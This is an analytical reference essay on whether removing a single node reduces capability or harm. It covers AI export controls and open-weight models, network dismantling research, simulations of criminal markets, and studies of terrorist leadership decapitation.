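# Whether Restricting One Lab, Model or Datacentre Reduces AI Capability and Misuse

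## What does it mean to restrict a node, and what would count as success?

A network is a set of parts joined by links, and a node is one of those parts that an outsider can identify and act on. In a terrorist group the nodes are leaders and members, and in an online drug market they are websites, sellers and payment services. In artificial intelligence (AI) they are the laboratories that build models, the models, and the datacentres whose chips do the calculations. Restricting a node means taking it out of use or limiting who can reach it, as when police seize a website or a government bars a company from serving foreign customers. The usual target is a central node, one that carries an unusually large share of the network's links or activity, because its loss looks likely to do the most damage.

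On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two new AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for every user because it could not check nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. On 26 October 2019 Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the extremist group Islamic State, died during a US raid in Syria. The group named his successor on 31 October, according to the news report *Islamic State Names New Leader After Baghdadi's Death*.

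In both cases the government reached the node it targeted. Doing so does not necessarily reduce the danger that prompted the action, though governments have sometimes assumed it does. Senior officials in the Bush administration regarded the hunt for al-Qaeda's leaders after 2001 as "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to *No Silver Bullets*, an essay on leadership decapitation (killing or capturing an armed group's leader).

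### Substitution and displacement

A network can recover from the loss of a node through substitution, in which its users or members replace the node with another that does the same job. Islamic State named a new leader within five days of losing al-Baghdadi, but its spokesman gave only the successor's name and lineage, as Associated Press reported in *Islamic State group names successor to al-Baghdadi* (2019). Filling a post is weak evidence that the replacement works as well as the original.

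Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another place or service after one closes. The trade in computing power is a parallel case, though the activity that a government wants to limit there need not be harmful in itself. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies can use chips that are kept elsewhere. Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, supplies Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian datacentres, according to Associated Press in *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). In November 2026 the US Department of Commerce extended its controls to remote access through datacentres in third countries, as the law firm Dechert explains in *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

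A chokepoint is a node that others depend on and cannot replace quickly. A node can be central without being a chokepoint. For example, a shop may serve half the customers in town, but if there is a similar shop across the road, closing the first would mostly send its customers to the second.

### Training a model, running it and copying it

The AI models at issue consist of weights, a very large set of numbers learned during training. In the first stage of training, which takes the most computation, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model for particular tasks. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Engineers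 call running the trained model inference. When a person asks a question, chips use the weights to compute an answer. Both training and inference need compute, meaning the processing that chips do and the hardware that supplies it.

The difference between training and running a model matters because a restriction may affect only one of them. A laboratory ordered to stop its next training run can keep its existing models in service, while a company ordered to suspend a service still has the model's weights and can go on training a successor.

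How far a later restriction can reach depends on who controls the model's weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them only with chosen hosts, and customers use the model through a service. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, ban accounts, fix a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, alter it and remove its safeguards, which are the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent harmful use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can stop many casual users by deleting the files, but a determined user can find a copy that somebody else has saved or reposted.

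Publishing a model's weights does not, however, let everyone run it at scale. That takes specialised chips, which typically sit in large clusters and cost more than most people or groups can pay, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. Compute therefore remains a place to intervene once the weights can no longer be controlled. The lawyer Joe Khawam (2026) likewise argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

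The frontier means the most capable AI models at a given date. Open-weight models have usually trailed it. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model gaining a comparable one. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability.

### Four outcomes

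People who say that a restriction worked may have any of four results in mind.

Restricting a node could lower the **best capability in existence**, meaning that of the strongest model anywhere, including one its developer keeps private. It could also narrow **access**, so that fewer people can use a given level of capability, or reduce the **volume of harmful use**, such as the number of frauds, intrusions or attacks. Success also depends on **duration**, which is how long any of these reductions lasts.

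A model of AI costs by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, shows why best capability and access need separate accounts. Let *i* be the money that a developer spends on compute for training and *p* the performance of the finished model. Then

*p = f(i)*,

where *f* combines the price of hardware with the efficiency of the training method. As both improve, *f* rises, and the rise has two consequences. A fixed performance costs less, so more developers can reach it; Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and so the biggest spenders can keep their lead while everyone else catches up with where they used to be. The fall in cost can be steep. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard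 test collection, with 93% accuracy; by 2021 it cost $5.

If a government stops the biggest spender, the best capability in existence may stand still or fall back to the runner-up's level. The access effect continues, because cheaper chips and better methods keep bringing last year's abilities within reach of smaller developers. If a company instead withdraws a frontier model from public service but keeps the weights, access narrows at once and the best capability in existence does not change.

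The volume of harm can vary independently of both. The world's strongest model may account for little harm because criminals find cheaper tools good enough, while an older open-weight model may account for a great deal. The same difficulty arises with terrorist groups, because a leader's death could change the date on which a group ends without changing the number of attacks it commits before then, or the reverse.

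A restriction can reduce access to a model while also reducing oversight of misuse. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It could do so partly because it runs a closed service, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If such a user loses the service and moves to an open-weight model on private hardware, the tool may be weaker, but no provider is monitoring its use. According to the subtitle of *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), restricting access to models may undermine the safety it seeks to protect. How serious this concern is depends on how many users move and what they can do afterward.

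The value of a restriction's other effects depends on how long they last. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit harm depends on the time between a large developer discovering a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious or irresponsible users. A three-month delay helps a lot if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the new model can find, but if nobody uses the time, the same harm happens three months later.

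### A simple model of what a removal costs

The following framework is original to this reference, and the numbers in the example are invented. It scores capability on a single scale and describes what happens to an AI model's users when that model is removed.

- Capability lost by a user who switches = score of the removed model − score of the best model left.
- Time lost, in years = capability lost ÷ points of progress per year.
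- Fall in total use = the removed node's share of use × the fraction of its users who do not switch.

The time calculation assumes that the remaining models keep improving at the same rate as before the restriction. A user who has switched to a weaker model then waits until an available model matches the removed one.

In a hypothetical example with three models, the leader scores 100, a rival closed model scores 97 and the best open-weight model scores 90. Scores rise by one point a month. The leader accounts for 40% of all use, and if it disappears, 80% of its users switch to rivals.

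If the leader is removed, each user who switches loses 100 − 97 = 3 points, or three months of progress at 12 points a year. Removing both closed models leaves only the open-weight one, so a user of the leader loses 100 − 90 = 10 points, or ten months. Removing the leader alone also cuts total use by 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, because 40 of every 100 uses went through the leader, and 8 of those stop while 32 continue elsewhere.

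Restricting two nodes together can reduce capability by more than the sum of restricting each alone. If the government removes only the 97-point model, users who can move to the leader lose no capability. If it removes the leader as well, they lose 10 points. Testing the removal of each closed model separately would show a loss of 3 points for the leader and none for the other, and would miss most of the effect of removing both. Because the open-weight model in this example scores 90, no action against closed services can push a user below that score as long as the user can find a copy and the hardware to run it.

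Total use would fall by the node's full 40% share only if none of its users switched to a substitute. The 8% fall in total use may well overstate the fall in harmful use, because the users who give up are unlikely to be a random fifth. Somebody planning a serious crime has more reason than a casual user to look for a substitute.

Existing policy includes comparisons similar to the subtraction at the centre of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "marginal risk", the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Removing a node reverses that comparison. Anthropic has proposed a similar test for jailbreaks, the techniques that get round a model's safeguards. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. The *International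 AI Safety Report* also warns that small increases in marginal risk, each acceptable by itself, can accumulate over successive releases.

Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models at 8 index points, alongside the four-month lag. Dividing the gap by the lag, which gives 24 points a year, is too crude a way to estimate the rate of progress, because models arrive in jumps and an average gap need not match an average lag. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks, which are standard tests whose questions anyone can see, understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In the model behind the example, doubling the gap at a fixed rate of progress doubles the delay that a removal causes.

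### What the model leaves out

A single score doesn't show thresholds in what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, which improves continuously, from capabilities, which may appear abruptly. A three-point difference in score might make no practical difference to a fraudster writing emails, but it might also separate a model that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack from one that can't. Counting uses doesn't measure severity either, since one successful attack on a hospital may outweigh thousands of petty frauds.

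The model also assumes that the rest of the network stays the same, but networks adapt. Some engineers are building systems for decentralised training, in which several independent parties at different sites train one AI model together, usually over the internet. Kryś and colleagues describe how the chips in a peer-to-peer system of this kind can reorganise when one fails, carry on and take in a replacement, although no such system was fully decentralised when they wrote in 2025. A rival laboratory may also adapt, for instance by using the revenue from its new customers to buy more chips, and the time lost would then be shorter than the division suggests.

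The error runs the other way when rivals depend on the leader. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, argues that killing or capturing a terrorist leader is most likely to work when the leader performs functions the organisation needs. AI developers can depend on a leading model through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. If the rivals in the example owed part of their 12 points a year to the leader's outputs, their progress would slow once the leader had gone, and three months would be too low an estimate.

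Finally, a restriction, or the threat of one, may change what other developers release. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Both moves followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The proposal may not have caused them, since Tencent's chief AI scientist said models were nearing the point where they could do real harm, which is reason enough for caution even without a ban. But if developers do respond to such proposals, a rule aimed at a few products can lower the open-weight floor that the model treats as fixed.

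## When does removing a central node break up a network?

The substitution model above includes users who switch products but not the links between nodes. Removing one node from a smuggling ring or a computer network can also cut off others, and the number depends on how the nodes are linked.

In a network of nine people, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan all deal with one another, and so do Fay, Gus, Hal and Ivy. Eve deals only with Dan and Fay, and is the only connection between the two groups. A node's degree is the number of links it has. Dan and Fay have the highest degree, four each, and Eve has the lowest, two. Betweenness centrality counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Every message from one group to the other passes through Eve, so she lies between 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of people. Dan lies between 15 pairs and Gus between none, since Gus's contacts all deal with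 each other directly. Police who targeted the people with the highest degree would arrest Dan or Fay rather than Eve, who has the highest betweenness. Removing Eve splits the network into two groups of four, while removing Dan separates three people from the other five.

Whether a network has an obvious weak point depends on its layout. In a star of eleven nodes, ten outer nodes each link only to a central hub, so removing the hub leaves ten isolated nodes. In a ring of eleven, each node links to two neighbours, and removing any one node leaves the other ten connected in a chain. The star's hub is on the shortest path between all 45 pairs of other nodes. Each node in the ring is on the shortest path between 10 of the 45 pairs, so an attacker has no reason to prefer one to another. A second loss usually breaks the ring, because eight of the ten remaining nodes are in the interior of the chain.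 The star usually stays connected after a random failure, because ten of its eleven nodes are outer ones and losing any of them leaves the rest connected.

### Random failure and targeted removal

Large networks show the same contrast. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási generated two kinds of network by computer, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In a random network, links connect nodes by chance, so most nodes have close to the average of four links. In a scale-free network, each new node tends to attach to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs and many others have only one or two links.

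They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, losing 5% of nodes at random did not change that length, but losing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the random network, the order of removal hardly affected path length, because no node was much more important than the rest.

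Albert and his co-authors repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of nodes had no effect on path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. The network broke up once about the best-connected 3% of nodes had been removed. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up at 6.7%. On the Internet map, 3% is about 186 nodes, so even a network with very prominent hubs did not break up when it lost one hub.

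### How many nodes have to go?

The usual measure of whether a network has broken up is the size of its largest connected component, the biggest set of nodes that can all reach one another. *The structure and function of complex networks* calls the share of nodes in that component perhaps the simplest indicator of resilience.

A formula predicts when a large component exists. Let *k* be a node's degree, and let κ (kappa) be the mean of *k*² divided by the mean of *k*. In a large network with otherwise random links, a large component exists if

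κ > 2,

as *Network resilience* (2020) sets out. To see why, pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to turn up this way as a node with one, and for that reason the formula squares the degrees. The node at the end has κ links on average. One of them is the link just followed, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If that number is above one, the path keeps branching until it takes in a sizeable part of the network. Below one, it dies out.

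Now remove a fraction *f* of the nodes at random. Each onward link leads to a surviving node with probability 1 − *f*, so a large component survives only while (1 − *f*)(κ − 1) is greater than 1. The network therefore breaks up at

*f* = 1 − 1/(κ − 1).

In a random network with a mean degree of 4, the mean squared degree is 20, so κ = 20 ÷ 4 = 5. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/4, which means three-quarters of the nodes can fail before the network disintegrates.

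Albert and colleagues give a much lower figure, about 28%, for both random and targeted removal in a random network of this kind. That figure cannot be right for random removal, because with 28% of nodes gone, each step would still lead on to an average of 0.72 × 4 = 2.9 surviving nodes, nearly three times the number needed for a large component. The results on path length do not depend on this figure.

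A network with hubs can lose more nodes at random before it breaks up, because hubs raise the average of the squared number of links per node. *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* derives the extreme case, in which a network with the Internet's pattern of links keeps a large connected component however many nodes fail at random. *Network robustness and fragility* uses a more realistic model that limits how many links a node is likely to have, and finds that more than 80% of nodes can still be removed at random before the network breaks up.

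None of these thresholds applies to targeted removal. The formula assumes that the nodes removed are typical, so that the remaining nodes have the same mix of degrees as before. An attacker who removes the best-connected nodes first takes away far more links per node and leaves a network with a lower κ. In the random network with mean degree 4, nodes with five or more links make up 37% of all nodes. Removing all of them cuts the average number of onward links to surviving nodes from 4 to 0.95, just under the one that a large component needs. Choosing targets by degree therefore lowers the threshold from 75% to about 37%, even in a network without real hubs. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* points out that an attack becomes disruptive even before the network reaches its threshold.

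Eve's position shows that degree is not the best guide to a target. Researchers on network dismantling look for the smallest set of nodes whose removal breaks a network into pieces of a chosen size. No known method solves this exactly for large networks in a reasonable time, so they rely on approximations, whose success depends heavily on the network's layout. *NetBreaker* (2026) is an attempt to compare these approximations fairly by testing 30 methods and variants on 185 real networks. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) examines how networks break up when the targets are close to ideal. The large component disappeared abruptly in simulated networks with very different patterns of links, and tests on real networks supported the result. An attacker could therefore remove many well-chosen nodes, see that the network still looked whole, and give up shortly before it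 would have collapsed.

Police can rarely choose the ideal people to arrest. Between 2014 and 2016, the Brazilian Federal Police raided a child abuse ring on the dark web, the part of the Internet that people reach through anonymising software. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, reconstructed the network from the police data. Only 7.4% of the forum's users shared relevant content, but police would have had to remove about 60% of this core group to break its connections completely. The arrests they made did about as much damage to the network as removing users at random.

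One reason for poor targeting is poor information. Lambiotte (2025) describes data on covert networks as often incomplete, inaccurate and unreliable, partly because surveillance misses important communications. Even one missing link can make the analysis wrong. If Cleo and Gus also talk to each other without the police knowing, arresting Eve doesn't separate anyone.

### Networks designed with arrests in mind

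Members of a covert group can choose their links to limit the damage from an arrest. Each link helps them coordinate but also gives a captured member someone to betray. *A game of hide and seek in networks* (2020) analyses how a leader should design the organisation and choose where to hide within it. A leader whom members can reach more easily is also easier for pursuers to reach. The best layouts in that analysis include cycles (rings like the one above) and core-periphery networks, which have a tightly linked centre and loosely attached outer members.

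The star passes messages faster than the ring, because its members are 1.8 steps apart on average, compared with 3 in the ring. To compare secrecy, suppose that a captured member exposes all of his or her direct contacts. If police are equally likely to catch anybody, the two networks are about equally secret, with an average of 74% of the star's members and 73% of the ring's staying hidden after one arrest. But people with many contacts tend to attract attention, and the star's hub is connected to every other member. If the chance of arrest is proportional to the number of contacts, the star's figure falls to 41% and the ring's stays at 73%.

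*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) covers models that score a covert network by multiplying a measure of information flow by a measure of secrecy. The best layout depends on the risk. When detection is unlikely, it is best to connect every member to every other. When outsiders can intercept messages but all members are equally exposed, a star is best. When a central position increases exposure, reinforced rings, wheels and networks of small cells do better.

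Groups that have lived under heavy police pressure for years should therefore have fewer hubs, which makes them safer but slows their coordination. Pressure can thus reduce what a group can do without breaking it up. A marketplace is less able to hide its hubs, because sellers need strangers to find and trust them.

### Connection is not the same as function

The largest component shows who can still reach whom, but not whether they can still do what they did before. Suppose that Gus is the only one of the nine who can forge a passport. His degree is an unremarkable three and his betweenness is zero. If police arrest him, the other eight remain connected but can no longer move anyone across a border. Suppose instead that each group of four has its own forger, courier and banker. Arresting Eve separates the two groups, but both can resume work the next day, losing only what they gained by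 dealing with each other.

*Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2025), a review, reports no consensus in research on network dismantling about how small the remaining pieces should be, because that depends on the application. It also leaves open what function an attacker should try to reduce. For example, a gang of four may be able to sell drugs but probably can't run a shipping route across an ocean.

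Bright and colleagues compared five simulated police strategies in *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017). Three picked people by their position in the network, using degree, betweenness or membership of a set whose removal splits it. The other two picked people who held money or the chemicals needed to make drugs. Removing people by betweenness disrupted the network in the fewest steps. This is a good reason to arrest brokers when the aim is to disconnect a group, but it doesn't measure how long the group would take to find another source of chemicals.

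Whether a central member is also a chokepoint depends on who could take over. A boss with three ambitious deputies is easy to replace, though they may fight over the job first, which may hurt the business. In a looser organisation, the boss may have been keeping contacts and resources from other capable people, and several of them may become leaders once the boss is gone. A specialist whose trade takes years to learn may have no successor. Even a supplier with few customers can be a chokepoint if it is hard to replace, as a seller of forged passports or chipmaking machines may be.

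### What happens when the network rebuilds

The analysis so far assumes that removing nodes doesn't otherwise change the network. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, tested how misleading that assumption is. They used data on all 16,847 transactions between 7,126 buyers and 169 sellers in the first 14 months of Silk Road 3.1, a drug market on the dark web.

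The market looked fragile when its network was treated as fixed. A tenth of the sellers took part in 56% of the transactions. Deleting ten sellers left about a fifth of buyers with no link to anyone, and deleting 35% of sellers broke up the network completely.

Duxbury and Haynie then simulated how buyers would react. They estimated from the data what led buyers to choose particular sellers, such as a record of good ratings, and gave simulated buyers the same tendencies. They attacked the simulated market in three ways, each at four strengths, and ran every version 100 times. At the lowest strength, removing the best-connected fifth of sellers caused no significant fall in transactions, because buyers switched to other sellers. Removing the least-connected fifth of buyers reduced transactions by 13.2%, and lowering all sellers' cumulative ratings by 20% reduced them by 13.1%, or about 750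 sales. At higher strengths, removing the best-connected sellers did the most damage.

The comparison makes the attack on buyers look better than it is, because a fifth of the buyers is more than 1,400 people and a fifth of the sellers is about 34, so the police would have had to make far more arrests. The result for ratings is more useful, since it suggests that a market of strangers can depend more on trust than on any particular seller. But these figures come from a simulation, and Duxbury and Haynie say that offline crime may respond differently.

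In criminal groups that make or move goods, people need partners with particular skills as well as customers. Operation Venetic, a joint French, British and Dutch police action in 2020, led to more than 800 arrests. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) says that within months the Dutch authorities reported very large drug seizures in Rotterdam, and that British drug markets soon returned to record levels. Seizures are an imperfect measure of recovery because they also rise when customs officers search harder.

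To study such recoveries, van Elteren and his co-authors built a model in which people choose both whether to commit crime and whom to work with. They fitted it to Dutch police intelligence on 295 people and 603 links between them, gathered up to 2023. A crew in the model needs one person in every required role. A person who takes part in crime receives

payoff = (*b* × number of complete crews) − (*c* × number of possible crews),

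where *b* is the reward from a working crew and *c* is the cost of being visible to so many potential partners. A person who stays out of crime receives nothing and pays nothing. Suppose that somebody could join four crews, three of them complete, with *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.11, the ratio that best fitted the Dutch data. The payoff is 3 − 0.44 = 2.56. If the one driver whom all the crews rely on gives up crime, no crew is complete and the payoff falls to −0.44. Quitting is now the better choice, though people in the model sometimes choose wrongly. They can also add and drop links, and so they may find another driver.

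The simulated police then made arrests. Each arrest cut a person off from everyone else, and afterwards the others could form new links only with their contacts or their contacts' contacts. Arresting people with high betweenness was among the most effective ways to reduce crime. Van Elteren and colleagues say this agrees with earlier research on criminal hierarchies in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014). The reduction did not last. Many networks returned to their previous level of crime after random arrests, and across the interventions the level fluctuated by as much as 50% from its starting point. In some runs, more people were committing crimes after the intervention, and the police had fewer links between them to observe.

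The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025) presents this as the reason real networks survive crackdowns, but its model doesn't support so strong a claim. Fitting the model to the pattern of links in a police database tests whether it can produce realistic networks. It is a much weaker test of whether real offenders would respond to arrests as the simulated ones did. The model also treats all roles as equal, although a boss can give orders to a courier.

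The two simulations produced different kinds of networks after an attack. The drug buyers became more cautious and bought only from sellers with good reputations, which concentrated trade and left the market easier to attack a second time. The Dutch networks tended to become sparser and harder to see. This is probably because buyers who deal with strangers need sellers to have visible reputations, while traffickers who already know possible partners are worse off being visible. Rebuilding can also be deliberate. *Novel Rewiring Mechanism for Restoration of the Fragmented Social Networks after Attacks* (2025) describes a strategy for moving links so that the network depends less on its brokers, without changing the number of links per node.

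A second attack works best before the network has recovered from the first. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, an analysis of a criminal network mapped from Brazilian police intelligence, argues that if police attack again before the network has settled into a new arrangement, they can treat it as fixed and use the simpler calculations in the earlier sections. The data were a single snapshot, so the study could not measure how long the network takes to settle.

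Fragile networks may also recover quickly. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found this in networks built on personal contact, particularly Mafia-type organisations. As a hypothetical example, suppose police cut one group's output by 60% for a month and another's by 20% for six months. The first group loses 0.6 months' output and the second loses 1.2, even though the raid on the first would have looked three times as successful in the week after it.

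## Do terrorist groups collapse when their leaders are removed?

Political scientists have hundreds of real cases to study, but they disagree about whether removing leaders hastens the end of terrorist groups. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) concluded that killing or capturing leaders does not. Two articles in a 2012 issue of *International Security* concluded that it does: *Targeting Top Terrorists* by Bryan Price, a US Army major, and *Does Decapitation Work?* by Patrick Johnston of the RAND Corporation. Jordan and Price still disagreed in their 2019 books, Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* and Price's *Targeting Top Terrorists*.

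### Counting the groups that no longer exist

Jordan's 2009 article examined 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004, according to The University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. The Dish's *Cutting The Head Off The Snake* (2011) reports the main result, that 53% of the groups that lost a leader fell apart, compared with 70% of those that did not. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) raised the possibility that an assassination or arrest invigorates a group.

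This kind of comparison can mislead. Suppose that 100 groups form in the same year and 40 collapse within five years, before any government has reached their leaders. Governments then remove the leaders of 30 of the 60 surviving groups. The removals have no effect, and 15 of those 30 groups eventually collapse, as do 15 of the other 30. Overall, 50% of the groups that lost a leader collapsed (15 of 30), compared with 79% of the rest (55 of 70). Removing leaders appears to help groups survive, but only because the 40 groups that collapsed early are all counted among those that kept their leaders.

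According to Price, Jordan judged the removal of a leader successful if the group collapsed within two years. Johnston notes that she also compared groups of similar age. But the 70% figure cannot come from the two-year test, because a group that never lost a leader has no date from which to count the two years.

Price objects to the two-year deadline for a different reason. If a group fell apart in the third year after losing its leader, largely because of that loss, Jordan's test would still count the removal as a failure. Price compares removing a leader to chemotherapy, which makes patients feel worse before it helps them.

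### Measuring the yearly risk of ending

Price's sample consists of 207 groups that were active in 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. He usually required at least four attacks, one of them fatal, though he also included groups on the terrorism lists of major powers. This rule excludes groups like the Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was to throw bags of paint at a German ministry. A study that included such groups would count them as having collapsed without losing a leader. But if police arrest a founder after the first bombing and the group never strikes again, the rule also excludes that group, even though it is one of the clearest successes of removing a leader.

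Price used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare patients who receive a treatment with patients who don't. The hazard rate is roughly the share of groups still active at a given age that end during the following year. A group counts as intact until the year it loses its leader and as decapitated only afterwards, which avoids the mistake in the example above. Groups still active in 2008, when the data stop, count as having lasted at least that long.

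In the Cox model, the version that Price used, the hazard rate of group *i* at age *t* is

*hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βxᵢ)*,

where *h₀(t)* is the ordinary risk at that age. In the simplest case, *x* is 0 while the group has its leader and 1 after it loses him. Losing the leader therefore multiplies the risk by exp(*β*), the hazard ratio. The full model has further terms for the group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and type of government of the state it was fighting.

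Price found hazard ratios between 3.6 and 6.7. These are ratios of yearly risk, so they don't mean that 3.6 times as many groups eventually collapse. If a group normally has a 5% chance of ending each year, a ratio of 3.6 raises that to 18%. Its chance of ending within ten years then roughly doubles, from 40% to 86%.

The range comes from assuming that the loss of a leader matters for one year, for two years or for the rest of the group's life. Price chose two years to match Jordan's test and still found a higher risk of collapse, so the time limit alone can't explain why they disagree.

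The table in Price's article shows 137 groups that had ended and 70 still active, but the text gives 131 and 76. The text's figures match the numbers of groups that did and did not lose a leader, so he may have confused the two pairs. On the table's figures, 93 of the 131 groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008 (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 others (58%), so even the simple count shows the opposite pattern from Jordan's.

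### Why a terrorist leader might be hard to replace

Price argues, in effect, that removing a leader works only if the leader is a chokepoint. He thinks terrorist leaders are chokepoints because their groups are violent, secret and held together by beliefs.

Members of a violent group depend heavily on each other, and a change of leader disrupts a close-knit organisation more than a loose one. The leader has no legal authority and must persuade people to risk their lives, which takes charisma that a deputy may lack.

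Secrecy discourages leaders from writing down how the group works, since the police might find the papers. It also makes them fear their own subordinates. Abimael Guzmán, who led the Shining Path in Peru, didn't prepare any of his lieutenants to command in his absence. Abu Nidal, the head of a Palestinian group, suspected a plot and had 170 of his followers killed in one night.

The third feature, being built on beliefs, separates terrorist groups from drug cartels. A cartel can attract a new boss with money, even when the job is very dangerous. Price cites a leaked 2010 US Customs and Border Protection report that concluded that removing important cartel leaders had no effect on the drug trade. A terrorist group needs a leader who can explain its beliefs and inspire sacrifice. When German police captured Andreas Baader of the Red Army Faction, his would-be successors may have been better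 managers, but they had weaker ideological credentials and never gained the same control.

This is a plausible explanation for why cartels and terrorist groups might respond differently, but Price's data include no cartels, so they can't be used to test it. It also fits one of his results poorly. If founders were so hard to replace, groups led by successors should end sooner than groups still led by a founder. Price reports in a footnote that founder-led groups did seem more likely to survive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

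Price's results on other kinds of departure are harder to interpret. He recorded 95 cases in which a leader resigned, died naturally or by accident, was expelled by the group, or accepted a ceasefire and entered politics. *Leadership Decapitation and the End of Terrorist Groups*, his 2012 Belfer Center summary for policymakers, reports that these changes also raised the risk that a group would end. Natural deaths would be good evidence that leaders matter, because no government chooses when they happen. A ceasefire is much weaker evidence, since a leader who accepts one may be ending the group himself.

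### Would the group have collapsed anyway?

Survival analysis does not explain why one group lost its leader and another did not. This can bias its results in either direction, which researchers call the selection problem. Suppose a group is falling apart and half its members are talking to the police. If the police arrest the leader in spring and the group dissolves by winter, the arrest gets credit for a collapse that would have happened anyway. But if a government concentrates on the most dangerous groups, which would have lasted longest in any case, targeting their leaders will look useless.

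Yearly records can also make it hard to tell whether a group's attacks stopped before or after its leader was removed. Price dates a group's end to the year of its last attack, once two years have passed without another. If a group carries out its last attack in March and police arrest its leader in October, the arrest and the group's end are recorded in the same year, even though the attacks stopped first.

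Johnston tried to solve the selection problem by comparing successful attempts to remove a leader with failed ones. A government chooses when to attack, but whether the attack succeeds depends partly on luck. In 1916, for example, a team sent by the US Army poisoned the coffee of Pancho Villa, the Mexican rebel leader. He reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. If only luck separates the leaders who die from those who escape, their groups should otherwise be similar, and any later difference between the groups must come from the attempt's outcome.

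Johnston studied 90 guerrilla wars between 1975 and 2003, which he calls counterinsurgency campaigns, rather than terrorist groups in general. He found 118 attempts on top leaders (119 in one of his tables), of which 46 succeeded. He left out rumoured plots and raids on places the leader had already left. His main comparison uses 103 campaign-years (each is one year of one war) in which somebody tried to remove a leader.

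Compared with a failed attempt, a successful attempt to remove a leader raised the chance of the war ending that year by 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 12 to 43) and the chance of a government victory by 32 points (about 18 to 46). Both margins of error are wide.

Successes and failures could also differ because failures made things worse, for example by angering civilians whose homes a missile had hit. Johnston therefore compared both with similar years in which nobody made an attempt. Successes still raised the chance of an ending by 28 percentage points. Failures lowered it by one to three points, too little to distinguish from no effect in this comparison.

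### What failed attempts cannot show

Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts assumes that luck decided which ones succeeded, and he could only partly test this. Successes and failures occurred in countries with similar wealth, armies and terrain, though the countries where attempts succeeded tended to have larger populations. These measures don't show whether the government had an informer close to the leader. If it did, the informer would make a raid more likely to succeed and also help the government win the war in other ways, so a successful raid would partly be a sign that the government was already winning.

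The comparison would be most convincing if every failure were a near miss, like Villa's coffee. But a third of the attempts Johnston studied were combat operations against a leader's unit, and an army that fails to catch a leader in battle may be weaker than one that succeeds. The success rate varied with the method, from 29% for bombs to 64% for raids and sweeps. Johnston controlled for method in some of his estimates and the results barely changed, but this does not account for differences between armies using the same method.

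Johnston's list of successes extends to 2009, when Sri Lankan forces killed Velupillai Prabhakaran, the leader of the Tamil Tigers. They killed him in the last days of the war, after overrunning nearly all the territory his group held. The government's victory did more to bring about his death than his death did to bring about the victory.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would cover only leaders whom governments chose to attack, and only the year of the attempt, so it wouldn't show whether the fighting returned five years later. Johnston warns against treating removal as a strategy by itself and says it is more likely to help as part of a wider campaign.

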